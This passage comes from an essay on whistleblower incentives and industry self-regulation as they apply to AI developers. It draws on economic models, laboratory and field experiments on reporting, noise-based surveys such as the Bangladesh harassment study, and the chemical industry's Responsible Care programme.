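The calculation assumes that the public knows what the voluntary measures are worth. If people overrate them, a company can prevent a law with weaker measures. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Few voters can judge a plan for testing AI models, so AI companies may get a lot of political credit for a weak one.

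An industry can go further and set up a body to police its members, as American stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators have done. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how hard such a body would look for fraud if it wanted its members to prosper. In the model, an agent invests a client's money. The client can't see the result, so the agent can report a lower one and keep the difference. Investigations and fines can keep the agent honest, but if investigations are rare, clients have to offer a generous fee for reporting good results instead. The industry body investigates less than clients would like because its members collect these fees.

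Government changes this if it can step in after seeing what the industry body has done. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) turned the model into a laboratory game with three levels of investigation. In their baseline, an investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the industry body. The payoffs below go to the industry's members and to its clients, whose interests the government represents.

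| Industry body investigates | Members, clients if government stays out | Government's best response | Members, clients after that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10, 1 | Investigate 67% | 8, 6 |
| 32% of cases | 17, 7 | Investigate another 32% | 10, 9 |
| 67% of cases | 11, 13 | Stay out | 11, 13 |

Without government oversight, the industry body investigates 32 percent of cases, which gives its members a payoff of 17. With oversight, the same rate would give them only 10, so the body does better by investigating 67 percent of cases itself. The government then never has to investigate anyone. Van Koten and Ortmann report that their participants' choices supported the theory.

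The result depends on the investment's chance of success and the cost of a government investigation. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the chance of success from 25 to 50 percent and kept costs the same, the industry body's best choice was to investigate weakly and let the government make up part of the difference. When they kept the chance of success at 25 percent but raised the cost of a government investigation from 40 to 55, the strict option dropped from 67 to 54 percent, presumably because a government facing that cost would investigate less. An agency that cannot afford to check AI companies is therefore likely to get weaker self-regulation as well.

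An industry body can leave customers worse off than they would be without one. In a later model, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found that the body's investigations can displace the penalty customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere.

These models suggest that insiders can strengthen self-regulation even without public outrage, provided someone reports. A tip with documents makes a government investigation much cheaper, and the prospect of cheaper investigations gives the industry a reason to check itself more strictly.

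### The insider's decision

A simple way to describe the choice is to say that an employee reports if

a × (V + R) + M > r × C

Here a is the chance that someone acts on the report, V is what correcting the problem is worth to her, R is the reward she gets if the report succeeds, and M is the moral satisfaction of having spoken up whatever happens. The chance of retaliation is r, and C is the harm it would do her. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) model a harassed worker using similar terms: a psychological benefit from acting, a social benefit from the report's consequences, and the risk of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do.

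Suppose the San Francisco engineer whose managers cut a four-week safety test to one week has $2 million in unvested shares and would lose $300,000 in pay while looking for a new job. Retaliation would then cost her $2.3 million. She puts the chance of retaliation at 50 percent, slightly below the 57 to 67 percent that Beri and Baker found among well-known whistleblowers, and the chance that anyone will act on her report at 20 percent. She would give up $500,000 to see the test done properly and $100,000 for a clear conscience, and she expects no reward. All the dollar figures are invented.

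Reporting is worth $200,000 to her (0.2 × $500,000 + $100,000), but its expected cost is $1.15 million (0.5 × $2.3 million), which is $950,000 more.

| Change, made on its own | Net value of reporting |
|---|---|
| No change | –$950,000 |
| Reward of $300,000 if the report succeeds | –$890,000 |
| Chance of action doubles to 40 percent | –$850,000 |
| Moral satisfaction doubles to $200,000 | –$850,000 |
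| Chance of retaliation halves to 25 percent | –$375,000 |
| Retaliation can no longer touch her shares | +$50,000 |

Protecting the shares has the largest effect on her decision and is the only change in the table that would lead her to report. A right to sue for them is worth less. If she thought she had an even chance of winning them back in court, she would still be $450,000 short, before legal fees and the wait. It therefore matters whether the proposed federal act's double back pay would include unvested equity.

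The ranking of reforms changes for someone who cares much more about the outcome. Suppose the engineer believes the model could help kill thousands of people, and would give up $10 million to have it tested properly. To her, reporting is already worth $950,000 more than it costs. Doubling the chance of action would add $2 million to the value of her report, twice as much as protecting her shares would. For her, the best reform might be a competent office to receive the report.

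The formula leaves out time. Iwasaki (2025) points out that an outside agency needs stronger evidence than a company's compliance department does, and that employees often can't collect it in the early stages of wrongdoing. The damage may grow while they wait. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) explains that an employee who cares about the damage therefore has a reason to report internally first and go outside only if the company ignores her. In AI, the time available can be very short. The engineer may have three weeks before the model goes on sale, and an internal inquiry could use up most of them.

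Incentives to report also change with politics. The law firm Debevoise, in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), describes lower whistleblower awards and reduced enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice. Both trends would make an employee less likely to report, but Debevoise still expects more AI complaints overall because companies are adopting the technology quickly and the public is increasingly sceptical of it.

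### Motives, rewards and penalties

The two engineers in the example want the same correction but respond to different reforms. In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) studied this problem from the side of a regulator that chooses how often to follow up tips and how severely to punish the wrongdoers it catches. They modeled competing psychological theories of why people report and found that the best policy depends on which theory is true. It generally involves neither maximum penalties nor the routine pursuit of every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

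The effect of a higher fine depends on employees' motives. It encourages those who want the company to suffer, but may silence those who fear that it will cost their colleagues their jobs. If an employee with a grudge complains however the company behaves, following up all his complaints does little to reward good behaviour. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87 percent of their cases and grudges in at least a third, so a real AI office should expect both, often in the same person.

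Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, give another reason to be careful with very large penalties. They model a boss who may abuse several subordinates. When the punishment for conviction far outweighs what he gains from abuse, each offence makes him less willing to commit another. A victim then has reason to think she is the only one, which makes her less willing to report because she expects no one else to accuse him. Accusations can become almost uninformative, and abuse remains common. One of their remedies is to reduce the punishment.

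This should be less of a problem for AI safety complaints, because several people usually see the same shortened test and can confirm one another's accounts. An escrow might help them coordinate by holding each complaint until a second person made a matching one, so that nobody had to go first.

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) assumes that reporting harms the employee, for example through ostracism or worse job prospects, and that an employee may also make a false report with some chance of success. According to Beri and Baker's summary, the best reward is larger when the wrongdoer stands to gain more from breaking the law and when reporting does the whistleblower more harm. Both the gain and the harm are large in AI, where a company may get ahead of its rivals and an employee may give up a very lucrative career in a small, close-knit industry. Beri and Baker therefore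 suggest paying more than the 10 to 30 percent of the penalty that American financial regulators offer, unless the penalties are large enough to provide the extra incentive.

However, the reward must stay below the penalty, or it encourages collusion. If a company pays a $1 million fine and the whistleblower receives $1.5 million, the two can arrange a violation, report it and share the $500,000 profit.

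This limit is a serious problem for rewards under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million. The first engineer would need a reward of $4.75 million to break even, because she has only a 20 percent chance of collecting it. If the reward were 30 percent of the penalty, the penalty would have to be nearly $16 million. Adding a reward programme to SB 53 without raising its penalties would therefore do almost nothing to persuade an employee with large equity to report, though it might persuade a junior one.

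Givati's analysis shows that the number of false reports, which critics of rewards often worry about, matters less than how many succeed. Suppose a company would gain $5 million by breaking a rule and would pay $20 million if convicted. If it breaks the rule, it has a 40 percent chance of conviction, or $8 million in expected fines. If false reports convict an innocent company 5 percent of the time, obeying the rule still carries $1 million in expected fines. Breaking it adds $7 million, which is more than the gain, so the company obeys. If the false conviction rate is 20 percent, obeying carries $4 million in expected fines. Breaking the rule then adds only $4 million, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks it. Rewards therefore need technical staff who can tell a true complaint from a plausible false one.

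De Mot (2024) argues in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* that some whistleblower reward schemes also give employers a reason to hire fewer workers, because each new employee is a potential informant. He finds that tying rewards to a worker's productivity removes this reason. An AI company that badly needs good researchers would probably still hire them but let fewer of them see the test results.

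All of this assumes a punishable offence. Where no law like SB 53 applies, there may be no penalty to share with a whistleblower, however dangerous the release is.

### Hiding one report among many

Even a regulator with good staff and large penalties can expose its informants. Suppose California's Attorney General investigates a developer only after an employee reports it. Once an investigation starts, managers know that an employee reported the company. If four people knew about the shortened test, the managers have four suspects. They can also warn all four in advance that an investigation will end their careers. If the warning works, nobody reports, so there is no investigation and the company never has to carry out its threat.

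*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), analyses this situation as a game between an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower. An authority that responds too readily to reports shuts off the flow of information, so its response has to be more random. For example, the Attorney General could investigate some companies that nobody had reported. An investigation would then be weaker evidence that any of the four employees had made a report, and a company that had threatened to punish them after any investigation might have to dismiss people who had said nothing.

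An employer or regulator can use the same idea in a survey. Boudreau and colleagues describe a method called hard garbling, in which a computer records every "yes" but changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen a serious breach of its safety framework, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, answer yes. The computer changes 20 percent of the other 950 answers, which adds 190 and brings the recorded total to 240, or 24 percent.

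A manager who obtained the records would learn little about any one of them. The chance that a flagged person really answered yes is 50 out of 240, or about 21 percent. But the company can still recover the true rate, because it knows how much noise it added:

(flagged share – 0.20) ÷ (1 – 0.20) = (0.24 – 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.05

Noise encourages honesty because it makes a "yes" less incriminating and a "no" less safe, since the computer may flag the employee anyway. Boudreau and colleagues tested the method on garment workers in Bangladesh and recorded far more reports of harassment than with direct questions.

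The computer has to add the noise to the survey answers. In an older technique, the respondent privately rolls a die, and the result decides whether they answer the sensitive question. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, show that in theory this is no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation, because they can ignore the die and give the safe answer.

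The method is imprecise for small teams. Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff, two of whom have seen a breach. If the computer decides separately whether to change each "no", the typical error in the estimate is nearly 8 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate of 5 percent. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this error by fixing the number of possible changes in advance. With 8 of the 40 answers marked for change, their formula gives a typical error below 2 points. Fixing the number does protect staff somewhat less if the records leak.

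Noise cannot protect a document the way it protects a one-word answer, which is a more awkward problem for AI. The most valuable report about a shortened test would include logs, dates and an explanation of what the testers skipped, and perhaps only one person could have written it. The company also could not fairly discipline anyone because of a garbled "yes", since almost four fifths of the flagged employees in the example had reported nothing. A board could still learn from a garbled survey that 5 percent of staff have seen a serious breach, which is enough to justify bringing in outside auditors to read everyone's test logs.

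### Why stronger protection can produce vaguer promises

Insiders can help with the weakest part of the unraveling argument, its requirement that firms prove what they disclose. When a developer says it tests every model for four weeks, outsiders can't check, but dozens of employees can. If some of them would report a lie, lying becomes riskier, which makes the developer's claim more believable.

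The same risk may lead a developer to promise less. Suppose a precise commitment to four weeks of testing earns a company public trust worth 10, and a vague commitment to "appropriate testing" earns 6. The company thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a launch deadline will make it break the precise promise, and it would lose 100 if the breach were exposed. If the chance that an insider exposes a breach is 10 percent, the precise promise has an expected loss of 1.5 and a net value of 8.5. If a new law protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of exposure to 40 percent, the expected loss rises to 6 and the net value falls to 4, so the company switches to the vague promise.

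A more disciplined company, with a 5 percent chance of breaking its promise, would stay precise, since the promise is still worth 8 to it. So once protection is strong, vagueness suggests that a company doubts it can keep a definite promise, and sceptical readers could treat "appropriate testing" as bad news. But they would have to read safety frameworks as suspiciously as the customers in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, and the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes give little reason to expect that.

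Lyon and Maxwell's model gives less reason to expect disclosure from a disciplined company. In it, a firm may not know how each of its activities turned out, and it chooses which known results to publish. An activist may audit a firm that publishes only good news, and punishes the firm if it hid bad results. More pressure from the activist makes firms expected to perform poorly disclose more, but it deters firms expected to perform well from disclosing anything. People already think well of those firms, so one more success adds little to their reputation and isn't worth the risk of an attack. Lyon and Maxwell mention that activists denounced BP, which had advertised its efforts against global warming, while Exxon, an outspoken sceptic about climate change, attracted less attention. A careful AI company might similarly decide that publishing a detailed framework would only give critics more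 to use against it.

How far this happens depends partly on the consequences of a breach. SB 53's fines are so low that a large developer has more to fear from bad publicity and investor lawsuits. Lyon and Maxwell recommend encouraging firms to adopt good internal systems for tracking their performance, because a firm that clearly knows its results has a harder time hiding the bad ones. For AI, a more direct remedy would be a legal minimum for each important test. A developer then could not protect itself by writing "appropriate", and the engineer could report a one-week test as a violation regardless of what her company had promised.

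## Experiments on reporting

In theory, employees should report more often when their employer cannot dismiss them or when someone pays them to speak. This is hard to test in real companies because researchers can count only the wrongdoing that somebody discovered. In a laboratory, researchers can stage the wrongdoing, so they know about all of it, and they can change one rule at a time.

### Protection from dismissal

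In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested legal protection on 648 people, nearly all University of Hamburg students. Each round had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. The employer could choose an option that earned 50 points and cost the third party 70, or 50 if the prosecutor detected it. The employee saw the choice and could ask for an investigation. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had asked, but an investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a 60-point fine. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a 40-point wage. Everyone was told that a fictitious law forbade the harmful option, which the instructions called "triangle".

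About half the employees were less productive than the available replacement, so employers dismissed nearly all of this group when they could. Employers kept almost every productive employee who stayed silent but dismissed 30 percent of the productive employees who reported, even though the replacement was worth 10 points less. Some people will evidently accept a loss to retaliate, even against a stranger in a laboratory.

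In the protected version, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had reported, whether or not the report was true.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
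| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of misbehaviour that prosecutors missed | 29% | 38% |

Protection made employees much more willing to report, but prosecutors responded to fewer of the reports. Detection did not improve, and employers misbehaved about as often as before.

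The prosecutors' payoffs explain part of this. A prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one, so following up reports earned points on average only if more than two thirds of them were true. Without protection, 71 percent were true, just above that threshold, but protection lowered the figure to 58 percent, so a prosecutor who cared only about money should then have ignored every report.

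However, unfounded reports cannot be the whole explanation. Another version of the experiment protected employees only if the prosecutor investigated their report, and a stricter version also required the investigation to find misbehaviour. The stricter rule cut unfounded reports from 72 to 19 percent among less productive employees and from 27 to 5 percent among productive ones, with almost no effect on true reports. The share of reports that were true rose from 54 to 76 percent, yet prosecutors investigated 79 percent of reports under both rules. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are once protection exists. In an earlier version of the study, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider were more confident about the cause, writing that fraudulent claims weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate.

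A rule that protects only people whose reports prove correct appears to work well in these experiments, where each case is settled immediately and without error. Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the rule, and they mention a German nurse whose employer dismissed her after a truthful report. Several German courts upheld the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

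Two further versions of the experiment more closely resemble an AI company that wants to keep its engineers. The replacement was no more productive than the weakest employee, so employers had little reason to dismiss anyone who stayed quiet. Fear of dismissal had a larger effect in these versions. Only about half of employees reported misbehaviour without protection, while more than nine in ten did with it. With protection, employers paired with less productive employees misbehaved in 32 percent of rounds, down from 50 percent. The fall among other employers was smaller and could have been due to chance. But prosecutors still investigated only 65 percent of reports with protection, compared with 94 percent without it.

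Unfounded reports are probably less common in real workplaces than in these experiments. A protected employee in the laboratory risked nothing by making a false accusation, while a real one might lose friends and future jobs. The prosecutors' reaction deserves more attention from lawmakers, because an agency that expects weak complaints may neglect good ones. Protection, like rewards, therefore depends on technical staff who can tell good complaints from weak ones.

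### Rewards, fines and public opinion

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, compared three ways of encouraging people to report. In their laboratory game, one player could increase his own profit at other players' expense. Others learned of it and could inform an authority that could punish him. Paying them to report, fining them for silence and simply telling them to report all made them more likely to do so. Fines had the strongest effect, which fits the common finding that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain.

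A fine for silence is harder to use outside the laboratory, because the authority has to know who knew about the misconduct. If a regulator could already identify the four people who saw a shortened safety test, it would have less need for a whistleblower. A reward encourages people to identify themselves. The finding about plain commands is more useful, since an AI company could add a duty to report to its code of conduct at almost no cost. It is unclear how well such a command would work if the employer giving it also wanted the launch.

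The same experiments give a reason for caution about internal channels. Victims of the misconduct were more likely to report it than bystanders or people who profited from it. They also reported more often when the misconduct had harmed the authority receiving the report than when the authority had gained from it or was unaffected. If a shortened test lets a product ship three weeks early, the executive in charge of the product gains, and so does an engineer with shares in the company.

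Paying people to report could also discourage some of those who would report because it is right, by making the act feel mercenary. Economists call this effect crowding out. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested for it in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The participants formed firms of one manager and two employees. To build some loyalty, each firm first worked together on arithmetic and on telling Klee's paintings from Kandinsky's. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplication problems or by breaking the law, which took $1 from each of six members of the public. Employees received part of the fund, so they profited when the manager broke the law.

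Each employee said in advance whether they would report a law-breaking manager. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and led to a $7 penalty for the manager. In some sessions, the whistleblower also received $5, for a net gain of $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The experiment also varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money.

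Butler and colleagues found that rewards significantly increased reporting without substantially displacing the motives that came from expecting public approval or disapproval. The prospect of being judged encouraged employees to report when the public could see the harm and discouraged them when it could not.

The finding on rewards is less certain than a sample of 471 would suggest, because only about 206 participants were employees, and they were divided among eight combinations of conditions, with about 26 in each. The experiment could detect a large effect of money, but it might have missed a moderate amount of crowding out.

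Other evidence is mixed on whether rewards crowd out moral motives. In a field experiment on absence from work, government employees seemed to share the aim of reducing absence but to object morally to taking money for harming their peers. By contrast, Beri and Baker cite a study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to collect 15 to 25 percent of the money the government recovered, gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though people have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way. In *Whistleblowing*, a review of the economic and legal research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) conclude that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects.

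These results may differ because the reports hurt different people. In Santa Barbara, the report punished a manager who had taken money from the public. A report on an absent colleague hurts somebody of the same rank, and a payment for it may feel like a bribe to betray a friend. An AI engineer's report could stop a reckless executive but also hurt colleagues by delaying a launch that dozens of them have worked on for a year.

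Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, for use in companies' internal programmes. These rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. There was weak evidence that they worked by making the report seem more moral. A well-paid engineer who would be embarrassed to take a bounty might find a donation to a cause she supports more persuasive, although it would not replace her lost shares.

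The results on public judgement may matter even more for AI. When Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data came out, people could see that it affected them. Cutting three weeks from a biological-weapons test has no visible victim, and the engineer who reports it may expect to look disloyal. If the Santa Barbara result carries over, confidential channels should help most with this kind of report, while publicity should help once the harm is plain.

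Rewards for people who took part in the wrongdoing have produced mixed results. Schmolke and Utikal describe two experiments that offered members of price-fixing cartels money for informing on the others. When the firms met only once, many cartels still formed and prices stayed high, but when the same firms met repeatedly, informing became very common and prices fell. Like a cartel member, an engineer who ran the shortened test may incriminate herself by reporting it.

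### The Bangladesh experiment

The most informative experiment involved real workers who had to go back to the same managers the next day. Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that employs more than 25,000 people. Its senior managers suspected they heard about only a small part of the harassment in their factories. Outside working hours, interviewers from a local research institute telephoned workers at two plants. They surveyed 2,245 workers, 63 percent of those they tried to contact. Most of the rest did not answer or had changed their number. About 80 percent of respondents were women, while more than 90 percent of managers were men.

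In the survey, interviewers asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Boudreau and colleagues randomly varied three features of the interview. Some workers answered directly, and others answered through the noise method, in which a computer turns some recorded "no" answers into "yes". Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies to build trust. Some interviewers left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor to make a leaked answer harder to trace.

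For the noise method, the researchers sorted workers by team and sex and chose in advance two of every ten consecutive answers to store as "yes", whatever the worker said. Interviewers entered answers as numeric codes that differed for each respondent, and did not know which answers the system would change. They explained the procedure to workers and told them that at least one in five responses would be a "yes". The researchers discarded all 101 interviews by one interviewer who did not follow the coding procedure.

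Noise raised the share of workers reporting threats by 4.5 percentage points (a 45 percent increase), physical harassment by 4.4 points (290 percent) and sexual harassment by 4.8 points (271 percent). The last two percentages are so large partly because the starting rates were low. In the comparison group of roughly 400 workers, only about six reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment, so the percentage points are a safer guide.

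Further slides on the study that Boudreau and colleagues presented in December 2024 give almost the same estimates with wider margins of error. It is fairly certain that reports of sexual harassment increased, for example, but the increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points.

The other two changes had much less effect. Leaving out the team questions may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment. Friendly conversation had no clear effect overall and may have made men less willing to report, perhaps because all the interviewers were women and the small talk made men suspicious. Some evidence suggests that the three measures worked better together than separately, which makes sense because noise protects only people who believe the interviewer's explanation of it.

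Some workers may have misunderstood the procedure, since they averaged less than seven years of schooling and about 9 percent of the noise group got at least one of two test questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues recalculated the results as if everyone who got a question wrong had answered "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked both groups one sensitive question without noise, about whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups answered it alike, so the explanation of the procedure had probably not just made workers more trusting in general.

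The script for the noise group also said that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and those words may have caused some of the increase in reporting. Boudreau and colleagues suggest a trial that uses the same script but guarantees only one "yes" in a hundred. If reporting rose just as much, the reassurance would be the likely cause.

### What the managers could learn

The company's existing complaint channels had missed most of the harassment. Boudreau and colleagues asked the workers who reported harassment directly whether they had also told the company, and used their answers to estimate how much the company would have detected.

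| Type of harassment | Workers the company would have known about | Workers who reported it directly | Workers who reported it with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The company's own channels would therefore have revealed about a sixth to a quarter of the harassment that workers reported when noise was added to their answers. Even the highest figures may be too low, because some victims probably still answered "no".

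The reports in the survey came from many teams. Of the 112 teams, an estimated 72 percent had at least one worker who reported threats, 40 percent at least one who reported sexual harassment, and 25 percent at least one who reported physical harassment. A company would have to change how supervisors in general behaved, because dismissing a few bad ones would not solve the problem.

Boudreau and colleagues also conclude that victims are isolated. In teams where one worker reported sexual harassment, the chance of finding a second worker who did was only 8 percent. They warn that a rule requiring two complaints before an investigation would miss most cases, and that an escrow for matching complaints would do little to help.

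This conclusion seems too strong. The estimate covers only the workers who answered with noise and named their team, usually about seven people, while the average team had 53. If 7.7 percent of a team that size had experienced sexual harassment, there would be about four victims. They might not know about one another, and an escrow is meant for that situation. An AI company could avoid the problem by surveying everyone who works on a model.

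The experiment did not test what happens when a company acts on the answers. Executives received only totals, and nobody investigated a supervisor because of a recorded "yes". If companies did investigate, supervisors might threaten harsher retaliation, and workers might use the noise as cover for false accusations. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of false accusations. Workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who would gain most from removing one, did not respond to noise more strongly than others. But this is weak evidence that workers would stay honest if a complaint could end a rival's career. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses to a noisy signal, such as training a supervisor or reviewing a team more thoroughly.

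Longer trials could show whether workers keep trusting such a system. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a related project by three of the same researchers. The project partnered with a workers' helpline, assigned whole factories at random, and surveyed workers repeatedly over 12 months.

### From forbidden triangles to AI risk

There appears to be no published experiment on reporting by AI developers or other technology workers. How well the results from experiments on students and garment workers apply to them depends on which part of those results one uses.

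Retaliation discourages reporting, money and anonymity encourage it, and recipients respond to what they think a report is worth. These are ordinary reactions that appeared in quite different settings, so the direction of the effects probably carries over to AI companies. The sizes of the effects are much less reliable. In Hamburg, an employee who lost her wage lost less than €3, and only if the computer later picked that round for payment. No employer ever heard about her. An AI engineer could lose far more, in shares and in future jobs. A reward of a few dollars can outweigh a loss of a few dollars, but we can infer little from this about how large a reward would outweigh the loss of a career.

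The groups in laboratory experiments are also made up of strangers, whereas researchers at AI companies often choose their employer because they share its aims. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Reuben and Stephenson in which people were less likely to report cheating in groups that had chosen their own members. On this evidence, a close-knit safety team might be less likely to report one of its own members than the Hamburg results suggest.

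The wrongdoing in the experiments also differs from wrongdoing at AI companies. Everyone in Hamburg knew that a triangle was forbidden, the employee was certain of having seen one, and an investigation always settled the matter. Some reports from AI companies would be nearly as clear. If a company promises four weeks of testing in its published framework and its logs show one, two honest people who read both will agree that it broke its promise. The experiments are a reasonable guide to reports of this kind.

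These experiments are a poor guide to whether an engineer would report a model she believes is too dangerous to release. Her evidence might be that the model gave useful answers to some questions about growing a virus and refused others, and that a determined user could probably get around the refusals. An equally competent colleague could conclude from the same results that a textbook would be just as helpful. The engineer may wonder whether she has reasonable cause to report. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people with this doubt.

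Unfounded reports also become harder to define. Suppose ten engineers at ten companies each report, correctly, that their model has a 10 percent chance of giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. On average, one of the ten models will turn out to be dangerous. The other nine reports would count as unfounded in the Hamburg data, although all ten engineers judged the risk equally well. A law that protected only people whose fears came true would leave those nine engineers unprotected.

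A prosecutor with the Hamburg payoffs would ignore all ten reports, because far fewer than two thirds of them are true. A real agency should use a much lower threshold when the possible harm is large. For example, a $1 million investigation with a 10 percent chance of finding a danger is justified if finding it would prevent more than $10 million in harm.

Researchers could study such judgements by asking AI staff what they would do in an imagined case. This would be cheap, but Schmolke and Utikal point out that such answers predict actual reporting rather poorly. A better experiment would be to hire machine-learning engineers for a short project, give them ambiguous test results and a manager who wants to release the model, and deduct part of their pay if they report a concern. Half of them would work under a written threshold for holding a model back, and half under a promise of "appropriate"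 caution. If the first group reported much more often on the same evidence, that would be good support for requiring AI companies to make their safety commitments precise.

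## What records from other industries show about self-regulation

Experiments last only an hour or two, so to learn whether companies keep their promises through years of deadlines and changes of management, researchers have studied industries that policed themselves. The best records come from American chemical manufacturing, because a federal law requires factories to report their toxic emissions every year.

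A self-regulation programme may make companies behave better, and may let outsiders see more of what they do. It can do either without the other, so each effect needs separate evidence.

### What chemical companies promised

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not restore its reputation alone. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Nash writes that trade associations have set codes like these for their members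 only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes prescribed procedures but no results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

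The codes might still have worked by embarrassing executives of lagging companies in front of their peers, or by helping companies learn from one another how to waste less. But King and Lenox also describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell good companies from bad ones. Once they all belong to the same programme, outsiders lose that information, so the programme could reduce transparency even if nobody lies. A careless member can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it took care.

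### Members against non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

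Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large, well-known companies and those that made mostly chemicals. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Reductions sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members.

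Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members' worse performance doesn't prove that the programme caused it. Suppose the programme has no effect, and that members mostly run old factories that can cut emissions by 2 percent a year, while non-members run newer ones that can cut them by 5 percent. Members' annual cuts would be 3 percentage points smaller because their factories are older, but a comparison of the two groups could wrongly lead someone to blame the programme. This problem, called selection bias, could also make a useless programme look successful if the companies that joined were the ones already planning to clean up.

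One remedy is to compare each company with itself over time. When King and Lenox did this, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their early emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier. Their safest finding is that members did not improve faster than non-members.

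Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, had a longer record, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and dealt better with selection. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In an example from their earlier draft, Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This may make Responsible Care cheaper or more useful for Dow, so its Louisiana plant also becomes more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. If many plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more than comparable plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause.

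By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

The method would make Responsible Care look harmful if Dow responded to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana. The bias would run the other way if Dow used cleaner technology from New Jersey in Louisiana. The result also changed between versions, and in the draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the estimated effect on pollution per employee ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. There is good evidence that the early codes did not reduce pollution much, and only moderate evidence that they increased it.

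### Fewer accidents

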